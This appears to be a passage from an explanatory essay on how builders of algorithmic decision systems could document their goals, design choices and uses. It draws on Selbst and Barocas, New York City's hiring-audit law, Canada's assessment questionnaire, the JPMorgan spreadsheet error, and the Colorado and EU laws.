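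An explanation that helped people judge a ruling would discourage appeals against correct rulings and encourage appeals against mistaken ones. Researchers could test for this by putting an obvious error, such as someone else's criminal record, into half of the imagined cases and checking whether people who received an explanation were more likely to appeal those cases than people who received none. If explanations made people less likely to appeal in both halves, they would be leading people to accept mistaken rulings.

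## Documenting how a system was built

The woman who lost her food assistance for renewing after midnight can read the rule, but reading it gives her no grounds to challenge it. When a company uses a rule like that, Selbst and Barocas would turn from the model to the people who built it. Those people decided what to predict, which facts to collect and what to do with the result, and nobody can work out their reasons from the finished model. Selbst and Barocas want developers to write those reasons down and outsiders to have some way to read them.

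### What the record has to cover

A record should cover the values and constraints behind a project, how these shaped the model, and how the institution uses the model's output. Selbst and Barocas use lenders as an example.

One lender may want as few defaults as possible, while another wants the most profit. Suppose two people each ask for $1,000 for a year. Ana has a 3 percent risk of default and would pay $80 in interest. Ben has a 10 percent risk and would pay $250. If a borrower who defaults repays nothing, the lender's expected profit is

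$$\text{Ana: } 0.97 \times 80 - 0.03 \times 1{,}000 = 47.60$$

$$\text{Ben: } 0.90 \times 250 - 0.10 \times 1{,}000 = 125$$

The first lender prefers Ana and the second prefers Ben, although they agree about both risks. They disagree because the managers chose different target variables before anyone looked at the data.

Lenders also face constraints. Few people understand both lending and statistics, and collecting more data costs money and may invade applicants' privacy. Before credit scoring spread, creditors worked with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid. A lender that returned to that practice would probably have to charge everyone more interest and might not survive against its competitors.

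These pressures affect how developers build a model. A lender that wants to reach overlooked borrowers may predict default, as a conventional lender does, but pay for extra data about people with thin credit files. The conventional lender may skip those data because they are expensive and regulators might object. Developers also decide how to treat outliers, which records to hold back for testing, which learning method to use and how much to tune it.

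Finally, somebody has to decide how to use the predictions. One lender might automatically reject anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 50 percent. A credit union that knows its members might send everyone between 40 and 60 percent to a loan officer. With the same model, the first lender accepts an applicant at 45 percent and rejects one at 55 percent, while a loan officer at the credit union reviews both.

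Selbst and Barocas admit that credit doesn't usually work this way, and they find better real examples in policing. Chicago used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime. The city sought funding to offer them more social services, but only put them under surveillance. The predictions would have been the same for either use. A predatory lender could likewise use an accurate model to find people in underserved communities who will accept a high interest rate, and the problem would be clear without studying the model.

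The browser rule from the hiring example shows what such a record could add. These entries are invented:

| Part of the record | Entry | A question for the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Values and constraints | The employer wants fewer people to quit in their first year and will spend $5 per applicant on testing | Is staying for a year what makes someone a good employee? |
| Building the model | Adding the browser raised the AUC from 64% to 65%; a test of initiative raised it to 67% but costs $12 | Should applicants bear the cost of a worse measure so that the employer can save $7 each? |
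| Use | The software rejects the bottom third, and no recruiter sees their applications | Why not let a recruiter look at the borderline cases? |

A reader of this record still wouldn't know why the browser predicts quitting, but she could judge the employer's reasons and might well find them poor. A record can also help a company, as in the courtroom hypothetical, where the engineer's tests showed that a strange feature had reduced a racial disparity.

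### Three ways to see the record

A record is not much use if nobody outside the company can read it. The most open arrangement for sharing one comes from environmental law. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the likely effects of major projects before going ahead. The agency publishes a draft, takes public comments and then publishes a final statement, which must also discuss the alternatives, including doing nothing.

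Selbst had proposed a version for algorithms in an earlier article on policing. Developers would publish their target variable, their data sources, the features they considered, the options they rejected and the effects they expected from each option. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) lays out a similar process for public agencies, with a review before the agency acquires a system, a comment period and then a separate period for due process challenges.

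A company could publish all this without disclosing the model itself, so Selbst and Barocas think trade secrets and gaming are no longer much of an objection. They expect companies to resist anyway, because the statement would reveal business strategy. Delay is another difficulty. The White House office that oversees environmental impact statements found that those completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. A lender might retrain its model many times in that time.

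The GDPR requires less public disclosure. Article 35 requires a company to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The company must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, and assess the risks and safeguards. It may keep the assessment private, although officials encourage companies to publish a summary.

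Selbst and Barocas rely on the duty to consult the data protection authority when an assessment indicates a high risk. In practice, the duty applies only if the company concludes that the risk will remain high despite its safeguards. A lender satisfied with its safeguards need not show the assessment to anyone unless the authority asks.

The third possibility is discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath.

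| | Public impact statement | Private assessment | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can read the record | Anyone | The regulator | The other side and the court |
| When | Before the system is in use | Before or during use | After somebody sues |
| Can readers ask follow-up questions? | Only in public comments | Yes | Yes, under oath |
| Main weakness | Slow, and reveals strategy | The company judges its own risks | Needs a lawsuit that survives dismissal |

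Legal discovery gives the reader of a company's records the most power, because a lawyer can ask an engineer why a page is missing. But it also gives the company a reason to leave awkward facts out of those records.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has tested whether companies will publish unflattering facts about their own systems. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, an employer may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

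For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the audit reports an impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. The four-fifths guideline corresponds to a ratio of 0.8. An employer does not have to say why it chose the tool or what else it considered, so the law requires much less than Selbst and Barocas want.

Even so, few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had posted both.

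Wright and colleagues stress that a missing audit does not prove a violation. Some of these employers may have used no such tool, and others may have decided the law did not cover theirs. The law applies only if the tool's output replaces human judgment, overrides it or counts for more than any other factor. Two employers could therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

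Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue for discrimination. Fines are at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination suit can cost far more. Several auditors said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then chosen not to publish it. This may be why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, even though auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below that level.

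For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, and found 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53 percent had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios and is counted here if even one is that low, so this figure can't be compared directly with the nine out of 386.

Many of the audits revealed little about how the tool treated real applicants. The law lets auditors use test data when there are too few real records, and 16 percent of the reports used it. Some relied on scores from a random number generator, and another used data in which every group had the same selection rate.

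Missing information was a wider problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a tool selected $s$ of the $a$ applicants known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\leq\; \text{selection rate} \;\leq\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}$$

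The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit is the rate if it selected them all. Suppose a tool selects 450 of 1,000 white applicants and 80 of 200 Black applicants. The rates are 45 and 40 percent, a comfortable ratio of 0.89. With another 100 applicants of unknown race, the rate for Black applicants could be from 27 to 60 percent, and the ratio from 0.59 to 1.33.

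On this assumption, 70 percent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. The researchers recognize that the unknown applicants probably did not all come from one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28 percent.

The city did little to check any of this. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes the state comptroller's review of the city's enforcement up to June 2025. City officials had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The staff also phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department.

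Enforcement may now improve. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, and it has since gained a new commissioner, more staff and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities.

The New York evidence so far is mostly about incentives under weak enforcement. It doesn't show whether a full account of a developer's reasons would help anyone judge a model. But an employer that won't publish a bad ratio seems unlikely to volunteer that it rejected a fairer tool because of its price.

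### Canada's questionnaire and the banks' reviewers

Canada's federal government has required something closer to an impact assessment since 2020. Before a department automates decisions about people, its staff must complete an online questionnaire about the project, the data and the likely effects, and publish the results. The answers produce a score that puts the system into one of four levels. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision.

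The department answers the questions itself, and its answers can change the requirements it must meet. For example, a project with a risk score of 58 percent falls in the third level, which starts just above 50. If the department's answers about safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the government takes 15 percent off the risk score. That moves the project to the second level, where the system may decide without a person. The reduction is sensible if the safeguards work, but it depends on the department's own description of them.

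Selbst's *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) notes doubts about how often departments fill in the form when the rules require it, citing a report in the Globe and Mail. According to the newspaper, Canada's privacy commissioner found that the Department of National Defence had skirted the federal rules when it used AI.

US banks have more experience than most companies with internal records of this kind. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC advised banks to document their models in enough detail for an outsider to understand them, and to have independent, competent staff challenge the developers. They also advised developers to consider where their data came from, whether the data were biased and how the model would cope with new situations. Selbst and Barocas think this guidance was a step in the right direction but was mostly about whether a model predicts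 well, so a bank could follow it perfectly without asking whether its goal was fair.

Reviewers can miss mistakes even on that narrower question. In January 2012, reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new way of measuring the risk of one office's trades. It cut the estimated risk by about half, and the office went on to lose about $6.2 billion. When the bank investigated, it found that staff had been copying figures by hand from one spreadsheet to another, and that a formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave 2/10, or 20 percent, when the correct result was 2/5, or 40 percent.

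The approval process did not catch the mistake, but the bank could reconstruct it afterwards from its records. This somewhat supports keeping records even when the people who write and review them are careless. But the records did not help the bank in time, and a rejected borrower might never learn that anyone had investigated.

### What remains of Colorado's law and the EU's duties

Colorado passed the first broad US state law on automated decision systems in 2024. It would have required developers to tell their customers what a high-risk system was for, what data had gone into it, how they had tested it and what its limits were. Companies using the systems would have had to assess their impact regularly. Business lobbyists pressed for changes, and legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it.

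Legislators then rewrote the law before those requirements took effect, and the new version appears to drop the impact assessments. Banks keep only the duties to customers described earlier. A customer will be able to find out that her bank counted her web browser against her, but not whether anyone at the bank had considered if it should do so.

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper. A developer of a high-risk system must write technical documentation that covers its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimizes, and the trade-offs made. The developer must keep the documents for ten years and give them to the authorities on request. This requirement is very close to what Selbst and Barocas proposed, although the public has no general right to read the documents.

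Some users of high-risk systems will also have to consider how a system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it, and report the result to a regulator. This duty will apply to public bodies and to companies that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, but usually not to private employers that screen job applicants.

The EU has postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. Until then, Article 35 of the GDPR is the main European source of such records. Nobody yet knows whether the records required by the AI Act will contain candid reasons or boilerplate.

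### Who writes the record, and for whom?

By 2021 Selbst had become more cautious about what an impact assessment could do. In his later article, its two aims are to make developers think about harm early, while they can still change the design cheaply, and to leave a record of decisions and tests that regulators can learn from. Selbst expects the first aim to be hard to achieve in the short term. Only the company has the necessary knowledge and staff, so it has a lot of freedom in how it carries out the assessment, and it will use that freedom to protect its profits and avoid liability.

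The second aim is more realistic, he argues, because regulators can learn even if many companies comply badly. If 100 lenders file assessments and 70 of the assessments are useless, the other 30 might still show that lenders commonly train models on past approvals without checking for bias. A regulator could then require every lender to check. This fits Selbst and Barocas's suggestion in the 2018 article that records could eventually support a standard of negligence, because once people know the common mistakes, a developer who fails to look for them is careless.

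A weakness in the argument is that the 30 useful assessments may not be typical. New York's employers seem to have withheld their worst audits, so a regulator who saw only the published ones would have thought hiring tools fairer than they were. Partial compliance is informative only if the companies that comply resemble the rest, or if the regulator can find out how they differ.

Hiring an outside assessor is an obvious response to companies writing their own records. Selbst doubts that this would solve the problem, because assessors depend on the companies for business and need a reputation for being easy to work with. New York's experience gives him some support. One auditor there graded tools on whether they had passed, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed one. (Employers may simply have kept the failures to themselves.)

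Compliance can also become a formality. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that US employers responded to civil rights law by adopting written policies and complaint procedures. Judges came to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. The same could happen with records of how a model was built. A lender might test one poor alternative to each feature, record that it performed worse, and appear to have considered the choice carefully. Language models now make it easy to write hundreds of pages of plausible reasons after the fact.

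A judge could guard against this by comparing the file with other records of the work, such as dated test results and messages between engineers, which can be obtained through discovery. A company's public statement doesn't allow for that comparison.

Even honest and thorough documentation may not be enough, as environmental law shows. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise" decisions, so an agency that has properly described the damage a project will do may go ahead with it. An employer could likewise record, accurately and after much discussion, that it considers which browser applicants use because this saves $7 a person. Making that reason public wouldn't make it a good one. Selbst and Barocas don't claim otherwise. They want people to compare the developers' reasons with what law and policy require, which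 is possible only if there are legal or policy standards for judging those reasons.

### Uses that no record can rescue

Barocas has since argued that, for some projects, it is not enough to ask whether the developers were careful. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), which he wrote with Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examines systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for examples and studied eight important ones, including COMPAS and systems used in hiring and lending.

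"Against Predictive Optimization" makes seven criticisms and finds that all of them apply to each of the eight systems it examines. A prediction may not show what decision to make. A model may predict who will miss a court date, for instance, without showing whether a text message would have got them there. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes. The people a system is used on may differ from those in its training data, and may change their behavior in response to it. Differences in accuracy between groups are hard to remove by adjusting the algorithm, and people seldom have a practical way to contest the result.

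The remaining criticism is that many social outcomes can't be predicted well. In a study published in 2020, each of 160 teams used thousands of facts about disadvantaged families to try to predict outcomes such as eviction. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one that used four facts.

Most of these problems come from the decision to predict individual lives at all, so better records would not fix them. Barocas and his coauthors conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before they use it. If they can't, they should not use it, however well they have documented their work.

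This position is stronger than the one in the 2018 article, where a good record might justify a nonintuitive model. The two are compatible, since developers could hardly meet the burden of proof without records. But inconclusive records now matter much more, because a developer with the burden of proof loses if it can't prove its case.

The argument is stronger for courts, which can release people before trial without scoring them, than for lenders, which have to turn some applicants away. A lender that gives up prediction needs another method, which may be less accurate and no easier to contest. The German furniture shop's strange model also worked for customers without a credit bureau score, and without it the shop might have refused some of them credit.

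Selbst and Barocas concede that even with documentation, some models will "both defy intuition and resist normative clarity". They expect the number of such cases to shrink considerably but give no estimate, and nobody seems to have measured the reduction.

The invented rule linking skin cancer to a lower risk of dying from pneumonia could be one of them. Suppose the hospital thoroughly documented how the model was built. Its developers noticed the rule, asked doctors to explain it and got three different answers. They checked it against patient records from two other hospitals, and it held in only one. Without the rule, the model missed slightly more of the patients who later died. The developers discussed this for a month, kept the rule and wrote down why. A doctor could read the whole file and see that the developers had been careful, but still not know whether to send the patient home.
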